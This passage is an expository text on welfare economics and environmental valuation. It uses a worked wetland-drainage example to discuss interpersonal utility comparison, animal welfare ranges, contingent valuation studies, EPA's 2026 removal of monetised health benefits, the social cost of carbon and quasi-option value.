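The priority rule can go against what everybody wants. Suppose the alternative to (4, 4) is a coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0), and both people want the highest expected utility. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the priority rule adds the square roots of their utilities, which gives 4 for (4, 4) and an average of ½ × 6.32 = 3.16 for the toss. A planner who followed the rule would refuse them the toss, although they face the same risks and neither could end up worse off than the other.

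The rules also need different information. Suppose we add 100 to every number, so that the choice is between (110, 100) and (104, 104). The sum still favours the unequal outcome, by 210 to 208, and maximin still favours the equal one. But the sum of square roots and the product now favour the unequal outcome too, by 20.49 to 20.40 and by 11,000 to 10,816. To use these two rules, we would therefore have to know how well off people are to begin with. The wetland table lists only changes, which is enough for the sum.

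The product, by contrast, doesn't need a common unit. If we measured one person's utility in units a tenth the size, both products would be ten times as large and their order would stay the same. This matters because of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *Welfarist Control Design* also describes. If we have only each person's ranking of at least three options, with no comparisons between people, no general rule can respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and also avoid making one person a dictator. Sen showed that some comparisons between people are enough to escape this result, so the question is where they should come from.

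### Finding a common unit

The arbitrary zero point of a utility function doesn't affect N(G), because each row is a difference. If we add 100 to a household's utility both with the drainage and without it, the difference is still −4. Mandler (2016) explains in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* that when we sum utilities, everyone may have a different zero point, but if we change one person's unit, we have to change all the others in the same proportion.

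If one household unit is worth k of the landowner's units, the wetland total becomes 58 − 80k. The total is −22 when k is 1, as before, but positive when k is below 0.725, so its sign depends on a value of k that we assumed without justification. Weirich's sum for a group also assumes a conversion between scales, since it starts from utilities already on a common scale.

One proposal, called relative utilitarianism, is to give everyone an equal range, with 0 for the person's worst outcome and 1 for the best, and add up the results. Suppose we compare draining the wetland, draining half of it and leaving it alone. The landowner's range is 50, the buyer's is 8 and each household's is 4. With half-draining, which had a total of +16, the landowner gains 28/50 = 0.56, the buyer gains 4/8 = 0.5 and each household loses 0.8/4 = 0.2. The total is now 0.56 + 0.5 − 20 × 0.2 = −2.94, so leaving the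 wetland alone is better. This happens because a household's loss of 4 now counts as much as the landowner's gain of 50.

The result also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a reservoir that would bring the landowner and the buyer nothing and leave each household 40 worse off. Each household's range then rises from 4 to 40, and half-draining is the best option again, with a total of 0.56 + 0.5 − 20 × 0.02 = +0.66. We could avoid this by fixing the range from the worst life a person could have to the best, but we would then be assuming that everyone has the same amount to gain and lose.

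Equal variance, a similar proposal, scales each person's utilities to have the same spread across the options, so it takes account of the options in between as well as the extremes. Suppose there are four plans. Ann gives them 0, 0, 0 and 10, and Bob gives them 0, 0, 10 and 10. Their ranges are the same, but Ann's standard deviation is 4.33 and Bob's is 5. After scaling, Ann's 10 counts as 2.31 and Bob's as 2, so Ann has more influence over the one plan that matters to her. If that plan is then listed twice with trivial differences, Ann's 10 counts as only 2.04. A scale that changes when we list a plan twice is hard to accept as a measure of how much Ann has to gain.

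Harsanyi relied on empathy rather than a formula. We can ask whether we would rather be the landowner without his wheat or a villager with a flooded house, in each case with that person's own tastes. Economists call the answers extended preferences, because they rank pairs of a situation and a person. If one observer could rank all such pairs, and lotteries over them, her utility function would put everyone on the same scale. But Mongin and Pivato doubt that we can know enough about other people to do this. Alice may imagine some of what Cleopatra or Shakespeare wanted, but surely not all of it. Two observers may also disagree, and the method doesn't determine whose scale to use.

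Keeney's method is more openly a matter of judgement. The landowner and a household are each given a utility scale from 0 to 1, and whoever makes the decision judges how far the landowner would have to move up his scale to match a move by the household from 0 to 1. If the answer is 0.4, then 0.4 × w₁ = w₂, where w₁ is the landowner's weight and w₂ is the household's. If the weights also have to add up to 1, they are about 0.71 and 0.29. A group that makes its own decisions has to agree on these answers, and Keeney accepts that it sometimes won't.

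Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several methods that measure welfare more directly. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. If the answer is two, a year in poor health counts as 0.5. This method assumes that a person's welfare adds up over time, and it leaves open whether a good year is worth as much to one person as to another. We could also treat the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice as one unit. Someone with finer perception would then gain more from the same improvement, which may or may not be true.

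Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when people's preferences share a common unit. Suppose that, for each person, an extra sack of grain always adds the same amount to her utility, whatever else she has. We can then measure everyone's utility in sacks of grain. They extend the idea from goods such as grain to any systematic way of changing a situation, and prove that a planner who compares people in such a unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add up utilities.

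However, preferences may have more than one common unit. For preferences that obey the expected utility axioms, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the product are all sums in different units. With the product, for example, doubling one person's utility counts the same as doubling another's. So the mathematics narrows the choice of unit but doesn't settle it. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that any of these units measures how happy people are.

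The philosopher John Broome accepts that value judgements are part of the scale, so that deciding one person's benefit counts for more than another's helps to define how large the benefits are. Nebel instead prefers to think that there is some way of comparing people that doesn't depend on such judgements. If Broome is right, we can't use the total to settle a dispute about whose loss matters more, because we would have to settle the dispute before we could calculate the total.

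### Money as the common unit

Analysts often use money as the common scale. Suppose the drainage is worth £5,000 a year to a landowner with an income of £100,000, and each of twenty households with an income of £20,000 would pay £200 a year to avoid it. The households would pay £4,000 a year between them, so the net benefit is £1,000 a year. But £200 is a larger sacrifice for a household than it would be for the landowner, and the households may offer so little because they are poor.

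Distributional weights correct for this by counting a pound for more when it goes to someone with less. A common formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

where η (eta) sets how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. With the landowner's income as the reference and η at 1, each household's pound counts as 5, and the total becomes 5,000 − 5 × 4,000 = −15,000. At η = 2 a household's pound counts as 25. At η = 0 we are back to adding up money. The sign changes as soon as a household's pound counts for more than 1.25, which takes an η of only about 0.14.

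Economists can estimate η from how people behave towards risk or from how much inequality they say they would accept, but these methods measure different attitudes and may give different values. The formula also gives two people with the same income the same weight, even if one is ill and needs far more money to live equally well.

A more refined approach is to add up how much money each household would need, at a fixed set of prices, to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines construct an example in which this method ranks two tax reforms that raise the same revenue in the opposite order from adding up utilities in a common unit. They also quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who called adding such amounts a "perversion".

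Sometimes we can do without an exact unit. Mandler describes a planner who considers a family of sums and calls one option better only if its total is higher in every one. Suppose we are confident only that a household unit is worth k of the landowner's units, with k between 0.5 and 1.5. We then can't say whether draining the whole wetland is better than leaving it alone, since the answer changes at k = 0.725. But half-draining has a total of 32 − 16k, so it beats leaving the wetland alone for any k below 2, and it beats draining everything for any k above about 0.41. It is therefore the best of the three plans anywhere in the range, provided the birds don't lose too much.

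### Animals and welfare ranges

Greaves interprets the individual rankings in Harsanyi's theorem as being about what is better for someone rather than what they prefer. On this interpretation, the theorem could cover a bird, even though we can't ask it whether it would accept a gamble, as long as there are facts about which prospects are better for it.

Experiments can show how an animal ranks some things. Researchers have tested how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest, and compared that with what she will do for food. These tests measure how much a nest matters to a hen relative to food, but not relative to how much a dry house matters to a human. Giving every being's utility the same range would be a strange solution, because the difference between a bee's best and worst life would then count as much as the difference between a person's.

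Researchers therefore try to estimate an animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst it can feel, as a fraction of the human range. They list traits that might indicate how intense an animal's experiences can be, such as learning from pain, playing or showing signs of anxiety, and look for evidence of each trait in each species. They then use one or more theories of how the traits relate to welfare to convert the results into a fraction. Since it is uncertain whether some animals feel anything, they can multiply the fraction by the probability that the animal is sentient. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has used this kind of method for pigs, chickens, bees and other animals.

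We can apply this to the birds in the wetland. Suppose that the human range over a season is worth 100 units and that half-draining would make 40 birds each lose 5% of their range. If a bird's range is a fraction r of ours, the birds lose 40 × 0.05 × 100r = 200r. The total without the birds was 16, so half-draining is worthwhile if r is below 0.08. If r is 0.1 for a sentient bird and the chance of sentience is 0.7, the birds' expected loss is 14 and the total is +2. If we were certain that they are sentient, the loss would be 20 and the total −4.

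Reasonable methods can disagree by much more than that. A chicken has a few hundred million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so if welfare ranges were proportional to neuron count, a chicken's would be less than 1% of ours. Counting traits can give a figure many times higher. Some animals may even suffer more intensely than we would, because they can't tell themselves that the pain will soon be over.

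Small fractions can still dominate the total when there are enough animals. If a million insects in the marsh each lost 5% of a range that was 0.001 of ours, they would lose 5,000 units in total, far more than anything else in the table. A farmer who counts getting rid of mosquitoes as a benefit would have to reconsider. This could be a reason to care about insects, or a reason to doubt that we should multiply such uncertain fractions by such large numbers. Leaving the insects out also relies on an estimate, because it gives them a weight of zero.

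Draining a marsh also affects how many birds will hatch, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover such cases because it assumes a fixed population. Suppose the choice is between 40 birds with a lifetime welfare of 10 each and 50 birds with 9 each. The larger flock has the higher total, 450 against 400, but the lower average. With a fixed population, the total and the average always give the same ranking, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

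### Does an ecosystem have a good of its own?

The wetland might also deserve its own row in the table, alongside the birds and the households. On one view it doesn't, because an ecosystem has no experiences and nothing can matter to it. It counts only because other beings depend on it for flood protection, nesting sites or the pleasure of walking there. If the table already includes those beings' losses, a row for the wetland would count them twice.

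Harsanyi's theorem assumes that only the good of individuals counts. By its Pareto condition, two outcomes that are equally good for every individual are equally good overall. Harsanyi excluded "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values", as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote him, and the same reasoning would exclude any value a wetland has apart from its inhabitants. Someone who believes in such value has to reject the condition or count the wetland as another individual.

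The philosopher Richard Routley challenged this view in 1973 with the case of the last man on Earth, who spends his final hours destroying every living thing he can. In a version where only plants are left, nobody will suffer or miss them, but many people still think he does something wrong. The case may not prove that plants have value in themselves, since we might only be condemning the sort of person who would do this. People who think that things without feelings can have value in themselves disagree about which things do. Paul Taylor held that every living organism has a good of its own, which a plant can achieve or fail to achieve without feeling anything. Aldo Leopold judged actions by what they do to the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals.

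It is harder to say what would be good for an ecosystem than for a plant. Left alone, many marshes fill with silt and turn into woodland. We might call this the death of the marsh or its normal development, and nothing about the marsh seems to favour either description. Harley Cahen argued in 1988 that natural selection gives organisms goals such as survival, but that an ecosystem's apparent tendency to keep itself stable is usually a by-product of what its organisms do for themselves. If so, a wetland that recovers after a drought wasn't trying to recover, and it is doubtful that we harm it by preventing the recovery.

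Even if a wetland has a good of its own, we have no way to find its unit. A wetland doesn't choose between lotteries, we can't imagine being one, and it has no range of feeling to compare with ours. The weight we gave its good would be purely a moral judgement, but we can at least work out how large that weight would have to be to change the decision. If the birds lose 14 from half-draining, the total is +2, and anyone who thinks the damage to the wetland itself counts for more than 2 units should oppose the plan.

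## How are harms to the natural environment given a value?

Even if the wetland has no good of its own, losing it deprives people of things that nobody sells, such as protection from floods, a place to walk, or the knowledge that bitterns still nest in the valley. Economists have four main ways to estimate the value of such losses: tracing the physical damage, comparing house prices, looking at what people spend on visits, and asking people what they would pay. The estimates are usually in money, so a rich person's losses tend to count for more unless someone applies distributional weights. They also cover only what people lose, so whatever the bitterns themselves lose needs a separate row.

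### Tracing the damage

A damage function is a formula that converts an amount of pollution, or some other change in the environment, into an amount of harm. For air pollution, analysts start with what a source emits and estimate how much this raises the concentration of the pollutant where people live. Then they estimate how many extra illnesses and deaths will follow, and multiply the number of each by a money value.

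Suppose a power plant raises the concentration of fine particles by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre in a city where 8,000 people die each year. If health studies suggest that an extra 10 micrograms raises the death rate by 7%, an extra 0.1 raises it by 0.07%, which is 5.6 deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the damage is $56 million a year.

The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that this is not the value of a human life. If people pay an average of $10 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 × 100,000 = $1 million. Economists estimate it from people's choice of safer jobs, their spending on safer cars and bicycle helmets,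 and surveys.

A damage function can include only effects that somebody has studied, and its last step requires a price. Damage to a field of wheat is easy to value because wheat has a market price. If pollution kills a rare orchid, researchers may be able to estimate reliably how many orchids died but have no price to apply to them.

### House prices and travel costs

Houses near a marsh may sell for more than similar houses elsewhere. An economist collects data on thousands of sales and uses statistics to separate the marsh's effect on price from the effects of floor area, age, schools and so on. If a view of the marsh adds 2% to the price, and 300 houses worth £250,000 each have that view, the view is worth 300 × £5,000 = £1.5 million to their owners.

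It is hard to estimate the value of clean air from house prices because places differ in ways the data don't record. For example, polluted towns often have plenty of jobs, which keeps house prices up and makes clean air look less valuable than it is. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone (2005) avoided this problem by comparing US counties that the Clean Air Act required to clean up their air in the mid-1970s with counties it didn't. House values in the regulated counties rose by about $45 billion as a result.

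House prices reflect only what buyers know and care about. If no buyer knows that the marsh holds back floodwater, the protection adds nothing to the price of a house in the village. House prices also leave out the marsh's value to visitors who live elsewhere.

We can value visits by what people spend on getting there. Suppose three villages of equal size lie at different distances from the marsh. Each extra £5 in travel costs means 100 fewer visits a year, so nobody would come if a visit cost £20:

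| Village | Cost of a visit | Visits a year | Value to visitors beyond the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | £5 | 300 | 300 × £7.50 = £2,250 |
| Middle | £10 | 200 | 200 × £5 = £1,000 |
| Far | £15 | 100 | 100 × £2.50 = £250 |

If people respond to an entrance fee as they do to travel costs, the keenest visitor from the near village would pay up to £15 on top of the £5 journey and the least keen would pay almost nothing, with an average of £7.50. Without the marsh, the three villages together would lose a benefit worth £3,500 a year.

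An estimate of a marsh's value based on visitors' travel costs depends on what we count as a cost. The estimate rises if we count a visitor's time on the road at £10 an hour, and falls if she was driving past anyway. Someone who bought a house beside the marsh to walk there every day has almost no travel costs, although she may value the marsh more than anyone.

Neither method can measure the losses of people who never go near the place. The economist John Krutilla pointed out in 1967 that some people value the mere existence of a wilderness they will never visit. Others want it to be there for their grandchildren. Economists call these non-use or passive-use values. They don't affect what anyone spends on houses or petrol, so the only way to measure them is to ask people about them.

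### Asking people what they would pay

In a contingent valuation survey, the interviewer describes some environmental damage and a programme that would prevent it, then asks whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it raised her taxes by a certain amount. The amount varies between respondents, and the share who say yes at each amount shows how much people would pay.

The best-known example followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Prince William Sound. The State of Alaska commissioned Richard Carson and colleagues to estimate what Americans had lost, apart from any use they made of the area. In 1991, interviewers visited 1,043 people at home, described the spill, and proposed having ships escort tankers through the sound for ten years to prevent another. Each household would pay a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. About 67% said yes at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and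 34% at $120.

From these shares, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion in total across some 91 million households. We can use the median to predict how a vote would go, but we need the mean to sum gains and losses. We can get a cautious figure for the mean by assuming that nobody would pay more than the highest amount that similar people accepted. Then 34% would pay $120, another 17% would pay $60, 1% would pay $30, 15% would pay $10 and the rest would pay nothing, which averages about $53. That would make the total about $4.8 billion, 70% more than the estimate based on the median from the same interviews.

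### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon paid for research too. In one study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to put nets over ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl were drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. So people offered 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

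If these answers measured the value of the birds, a hundred times as many birds would be worth only 10% more. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had suggested in 1992 that respondents may instead be paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and would pay about the same amount whatever the size of the cause.

Defenders of surveys blamed the study's design. The questionnaire also told people what share of all the birds would die, and the shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", which all sound small. The respondents were shoppers filling in a form rather than a random sample talking to an interviewer, and they had to think of an amount instead of voting on one. These criticisms of the study are fair, but a method for valuing nature needs people to notice the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds.

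The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then had to decide whether such surveys could help determine what polluters owe. It asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. In 1993 the panel concluded that surveys could provide a starting point for courts, even for passive-use values, but only under strict conditions. It said researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face. They should ask people to vote for or against a specific programme at a stated price, remind them that paying would leave them less money for other things, and mention undamaged places that could serve as substitutes. They should check that respondents understood and believed the description, and allow them to decline to vote. When in doubt, they should choose the design that leads to a lower figure. The panel would also reject a survey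 if people's answers barely changed with the amount of damage.

### Paying to keep and being paid to lose

The panel wanted surveys to ask what people would pay to prevent a loss, rather than what they would accept as compensation. The two answers can differ widely. In a 1974 study of wetlands by Judd Hammack and Gardner Brown, duck hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to keep the marshes the ducks depended on, but would want $1,044 to give them up.

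If forty such hunters used our wetland, they would lose $9,880 by the first measure and $41,760 by the second. A drainage project that benefits everyone else by $20,000 would therefore have a net benefit by the first measure but a net loss by the second. The choice of measure depends partly on who has a right to what. If the hunters have a right to the marsh, it is odd to ask how much they would pay to keep it. The panel still preferred the first measure because it was more cautious.

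John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that people wanted about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was about three for ordinary goods and about ten for goods without a market, such as clean air. Michael Hanemann had shown in 1991 that a large gap can be rational. Someone who gives up a mug can buy another, so he shouldn't demand much more than its price. But he can't buy a replacement for a unique marsh, and his income doesn't limit what he would accept for its loss. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) eliminated the gap for mugs by training people in how the experiment worked, which suggests that some of the gap comes from confusion but doesn't show how much would remain for a marsh.

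### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Richard Bishop and colleagues (2017) reported a survey that used much of what researchers had learned since the Alaska oil spill. A random sample of American adults voted on whether to pay a one-time tax for a programme to prevent a similar spill over the next 15 years. All of them read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost beach trips, and some also read about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails and young turtles.

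The first group would pay at least $136 per household on average, and the second at least $153. Across about 113 million households, the larger figure comes to $17.2 billion. BP's settlement with the authorities included up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the authorities based their claim on the cost of restoring the Gulf rather than on what households would pay.

Unlike the shoppers in Atlanta, people offered more when there was more damage. It is harder to say whether the extra $17 is enough for the dolphins, corals, snails and turtles, because a person who had already agreed to pay $136 might reasonably have little left to spend on them.

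### Hausman against the surveys

The economist Jerry Hausman thought contingent valuation was beyond repair. His 2012 paper, *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, makes three main complaints. People promise more than they would really pay. They demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it, which he took as a sign that they have no stable preferences to report. And their answers don't vary sensibly with the size of what they are valuing. Hausman preferred to leave environmental decisions to experts and elected politicians rather than rely on numbers he considered meaningless.

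James Murphy and colleagues (2005) looked at 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they did pay. People typically overstated the amount by about 35%, though in some studies they said they would pay several times what they did. Defenders of such surveys reply that people answer more honestly when they believe the survey will affect a real decision. Robert Johnston (2006) surveyed residents of a Rhode Island village about paying for a public water supply, and the survey predicted the result of their later binding vote well. But this finding may not apply to Prince William Sound, because the villagers were valuing water they would drink, while most Americans will never see the Sound.

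Carson and colleagues had also gathered 83 studies that allowed a comparison between surveys and methods based on behaviour. On average, the survey figures were about a tenth lower. This is reassuring about surveys that value parks and fishing trips. But the main reason for doing surveys is to measure non-use values, and we can't check those figures this way because there is no behaviour to compare them with.

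On the size of the damage, Carson counted more than thirty studies by 1997 in which people would pay more for a larger environmental benefit, and only a handful in which they would not. Hausman replied that the answers also have to add up. One group might say what they would pay for a cleaner river, and a second group, imagining they had already paid for the river, what they would add for a cleaner lake. The two amounts should sum to what a third group would pay for both. Desvousges and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test on a survey about river and lake quality, with the improvement split into four parts. The amounts people would pay for the parts added up to about three times what they would pay for the whole. John Whitehead argued in 2020 that the data were too erratic to support this conclusion, and Desvousges and colleagues defended it.

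A good survey can probably show that a loss is worth billions rather than nothing, but it would be unwise to let a decision depend on whether it is worth two billion or five. Hausman may be right that a bad number can mislead a court. But if we follow his advice and leave the number out, somebody still has to decide how much the damage matters, and they could easily treat the missing value as zero.

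### Pollution set against the output of industries

We can use damage functions to value environmental harm across a whole economy, as we did for one wetland in the table. Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus (2011) did this for air pollution in the United States in 2002. They estimated the emissions of six pollutants from about 10,000 sources, traced where the pollution drifted, and valued the harm to health, crops, timber, buildings, visibility and recreation. An extra ton emitted in a crowded city did much more harm than one in open country, so they calculated the damage per ton separately for each source. The total came to $184 billion a year, most of it from early deaths.

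They compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. In six industries the damage was larger:

- solid waste incineration
- sewage treatment
- stone quarrying
- marinas
- oil-fired power plants
- coal-fired power plants

Coal-fired power plants caused more than a quarter of all the damage, and their damage was about 2.2 times their value added. Other assumptions, such as a different value of a statistical life, gave ratios from 0.8 to 5.6, so under the assumptions most favourable to coal, the damage was less than the value added.

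A country can be better off with an industry even if the damage it does exceeds its value added. Suppose a power plant sells electricity for 100, of which 40 is value added, and does damage of 88, or 2.2 times its value added. If the electricity is worth 300 to the people who buy it, they gain 200. Assuming the workers and equipment would otherwise stand idle, the total benefit is 200 + 40 − 88 = 152, all of which would be lost if the plant closed. If a filter costing 10 prevented 80 of the damage, the total would rise to 222. Closing the sewage works would be worse still, since the sewage would still need to be disposed of.

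A ratio above one shows that an industry is getting something very valuable for free. If it had to pay for the damage, it would lose money at its current prices and methods, so it would have to clean up, charge more or produce less. We can't tell from the ratio which of these is best. The ratio can also make an industry look better than it is, because closing the industry would cost less than its value added if its workers could find other jobs.

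Damage from air pollution has since fallen. Peter Tschofen, Inês Azevedo and Muller (2019) estimated that deaths from fine particles cost about $790 billion in 2014, about 20% less than in 2008, even though the economy grew. The earlier estimate for 2002 was only $184 billion, but the two studies used different health estimates and prices, so the difference doesn't mean the air got worse. Farming, utilities, manufacturing and transport caused about three quarters of the damage from economic activity but produced less than a fifth of output. Stephen Holland and colleagues (2020) found that annual damage from power plants, including climate damage, fell from $245 billion in 2010 to $133 billion in 2017.

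None of these accounts includes non-use values. Their totals would also be far smaller without the value they place on early deaths. US regulators have now stopped using such a value for the two most important air pollutants.

### When a harm loses its price

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. These gases help form fine particles and ozone. For the first time in decades, EPA put no money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles or ozone. Its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) states that earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". EPA objected in particular to multiplying tons of pollution by a national average of harm per ton, because the harm depends on the weather, air chemistry and how many people live nearby. EPA will still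 count tons of pollution, and may return to money values when it trusts the models.

This complaint has some merit. Muller and colleagues gave each source its own damage per ton for the same reason, and nobody knows yet where the new turbines will stand. But uncertainty is a reason to publish a range, as Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, EPA had published ranges for decades. Its software calculates a range of possible values as well as a best estimate, and its reports showed how the results changed with different assumptions.

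Hubbell and Krupnick also point out that EPA gives costs in dollars even though they are uncertain, since firms often find cheaper ways to comply than predicted. EPA doubts that cleaning air that already meets the national standard brings much benefit. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the standard is a policy choice, and that most of the evidence suggests the risk of death keeps falling as pollution drops below the standard.

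Leaving an uncertain harm out of a net-benefit sum gives the same total as assuming the harm is zero. Suppose a rule saves firms 50 and does harm of either 20 or 200, with equal probability. The expected harm is 110, so the expected total is −60. If we leave the harm out because we can't tell whether it is 20 or 200, the total becomes +50, which is higher than the actual total in either case (+30 or −150).

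EPA replies that not putting a money value on health isn't the same as giving it no value, Newsday reported. That is true of the decision as a whole, because an official can still consider asthma attacks that have no money value. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told GBH that EPA already leaves out money values for the health effects of some hazardous pollutants and that no law requires a particular method. He added that a sophisticated comparison of costs and benefits requires both to be in money.

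The turbine rule is stricter than before for some turbines and looser for others, mainly large efficient ones that run less than half the time. Over the years to 2032, EPA's estimates add up like this:

| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of the stricter limits | $19.4 million |
| Savings from the looser limits | $53.2–106.4 million |
| Net saving | $33.8–87.0 million |
| Change in nitrogen oxides | from 765 tons less to 220 tons more |
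| Effect on health | no value given |

The range depends on how many of the efficient turbines firms build. If they build twice as many, they save more money, but total emissions rise instead of falling.

The two sides also cover different periods, because EPA counts the fuel that each efficient turbine saves over 30 years but counts emissions only up to 2032. We can work out how harmful a ton would have to be to cancel the savings. On the higher assumption, the efficient turbines built in one year save $20.8 million after their extra purchase cost, and emit about 94 more tons a year than the alternative. If those extra emissions continue for the full 30 years, and we discount future tons at 3% a year, as EPA discounts future dollars, they are equivalent to about 1,840 tons today. The looser limit is then worthwhile only if a ton does less than about $11,000 of harm. Someone who distrusts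 every published estimate can still ask whether the true figure is likely to be above or below that.

The 2024 proposal for this rule was much stricter than the final version. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reports that the proposal had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million. We can't put that figure in the empty cell because of this difference, but it does suggest that the health effects of such rules can be several times larger than the savings in the table.

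The change doesn't affect every decision. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026) explains that EPA must base national air quality standards on health alone, not cost. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* argues that critics exaggerate the importance of the figures because the Clean Air Act largely avoids weighing money against health. King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* that a federal appeals court refused in June 2026 to revoke a stricter standard for fine particles that EPA had adopted in 2024. But EPA had justified that standard to the public partly by estimating up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent, and people who want to weaken it no longer have to produce an estimate of their own.

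### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the total harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with extra emissions. They compare temperatures in the two runs and use damage functions to convert the difference into lost crops, deaths from heat, flooded coasts and other harms for centuries ahead. Then they discount the later losses, add them all up and divide by the number of extra tons.

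Estimates vary widely because every step leaves room for disagreement. The first Trump administration counted only harm within the United States and used figures of about $1 to $7 a ton. The Biden administration began with $51 in 2021. In 2023 EPA raised this to $190, using newer climate and damage estimates and a lower discount rate. It also gave figures of $120 and $340 for slightly different rates. Frances Moore and colleagues (2024) combined the published literature with a survey of experts and arrived at an average of $283, with the middle half of the possible values between $97 and $369. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig studied how the world economy had responded to unusually warm years and put the harm above $1,000 a ton. There have been few such years since good records began, so this estimate is hard to check.

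Draining a marsh can release carbon dioxide, because waterlogged peat rots once air gets into it. Suppose our wetland would emit 100 tons a year after drainage. At $51 a ton the harm is $5,100 a year, at $190 it is $19,000, and at $1,000 it is $100,000. If the project is otherwise worth $10,000 a year, it is worthwhile only at $51 a ton.

The US government now mostly puts no money value on greenhouse gas emissions. In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the official estimates of the damage they cause and disbanded the group that produced them. In May the White House budget office told agencies not to value emissions in money unless a law plainly required it. When EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it left out the climate damage. It argued that the repeal would change global temperatures by very little compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

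According to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, EPA claimed that the vehicle repeal would leave Americans up to $1 trillion better off. The institute's own model shows a loss of at least $700 billion through 2050, even though it covers only cars and other light vehicles. The difference comes from fuel savings as well as the climate. EPA counted only the first two and a half years of the fuel that drivers save with more efficient cars, on the theory that those cars' drawbacks cancel out most of the later savings. EPA's argument about temperature has the same flaw as a herder's reasoning that one more animal won't harm the pasture. Policies that each change the climate very little can together change it a lot.

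In September 2026 EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 greenhouse gas requirements for power plants. KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants* reports that EPA put the savings at $310 billion. In 2024 EPA had expected the same requirements to bring $120 billion in health benefits through 2047. If we took both figures at face value, subtracting the lost health benefits from the savings would leave a gain of $190 billion, and whether the repeal was a net gain or a net loss would depend on the value given to the climate damage. But the savings are also in dispute. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards* examined the repeal as EPA first proposed it in 2025 and found that the health damage alone exceeded the savings.

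## How should unlikely, irreversible and unforeseen side effects be counted?

Assigning a value to a harm isn't enough if the harm is irreversible, won't happen for a century, or has only a tiny chance of happening. People also can't assign a value to harms they haven't thought of.

### Waiting to find out

Suppose a company could quarry a wild valley. The quarry would be worth 12 in each of two periods and would destroy the valley permanently. A plant that grows only there may contain a useful drug, and botanists will know whether it does before the second period starts. The intact valley will be worth 40 in the second period if the drug works and nothing if it doesn't, and both results are equally likely.

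| Plan | If the drug is useless | If the drug works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry now | 24 | 24 − 40 = −16 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Never quarry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quarrying now has a total of 24 − 20 = 4, so it is better than never quarrying. But a company that waits can choose to quarry only if the drug turns out to be useless, and this plan is worth 6 on average. Waiting can therefore be better even when quarrying now has a positive total. The figure of 4 is correct, but it compares quarrying now with never quarrying instead of with waiting, which is the
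same mistake the landowner made when he forgot that he could plant an orchard.

Waiting helps here only because the company will learn something and can't repair the valley. If the botanists would not finish in time, the company would gain nothing by waiting, since quarrying in the second period alone would total 12 − 20 = −8. If it could restore the valley at no cost, it should start at once and stop if the drug works, which would be worth 12 + 6 = 18.

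The better choice also depends on the probability q that the drug works. Quarrying now has a total of 24 − 40q, and waiting has a total of 12 × (1 − q). Quarrying now has a positive total whenever q is below 0.6, but waiting is better whenever q is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of learning for someone who waits. If we include the valley's own value, a company that waits and learns expects ½ × 40 + ½ × 12 = 26. A company that waits but learns nothing would keep the valley and expect 20. The quasi-option value is the difference, 6, which is more than the total of 4 from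 quarrying now, so the company should wait.

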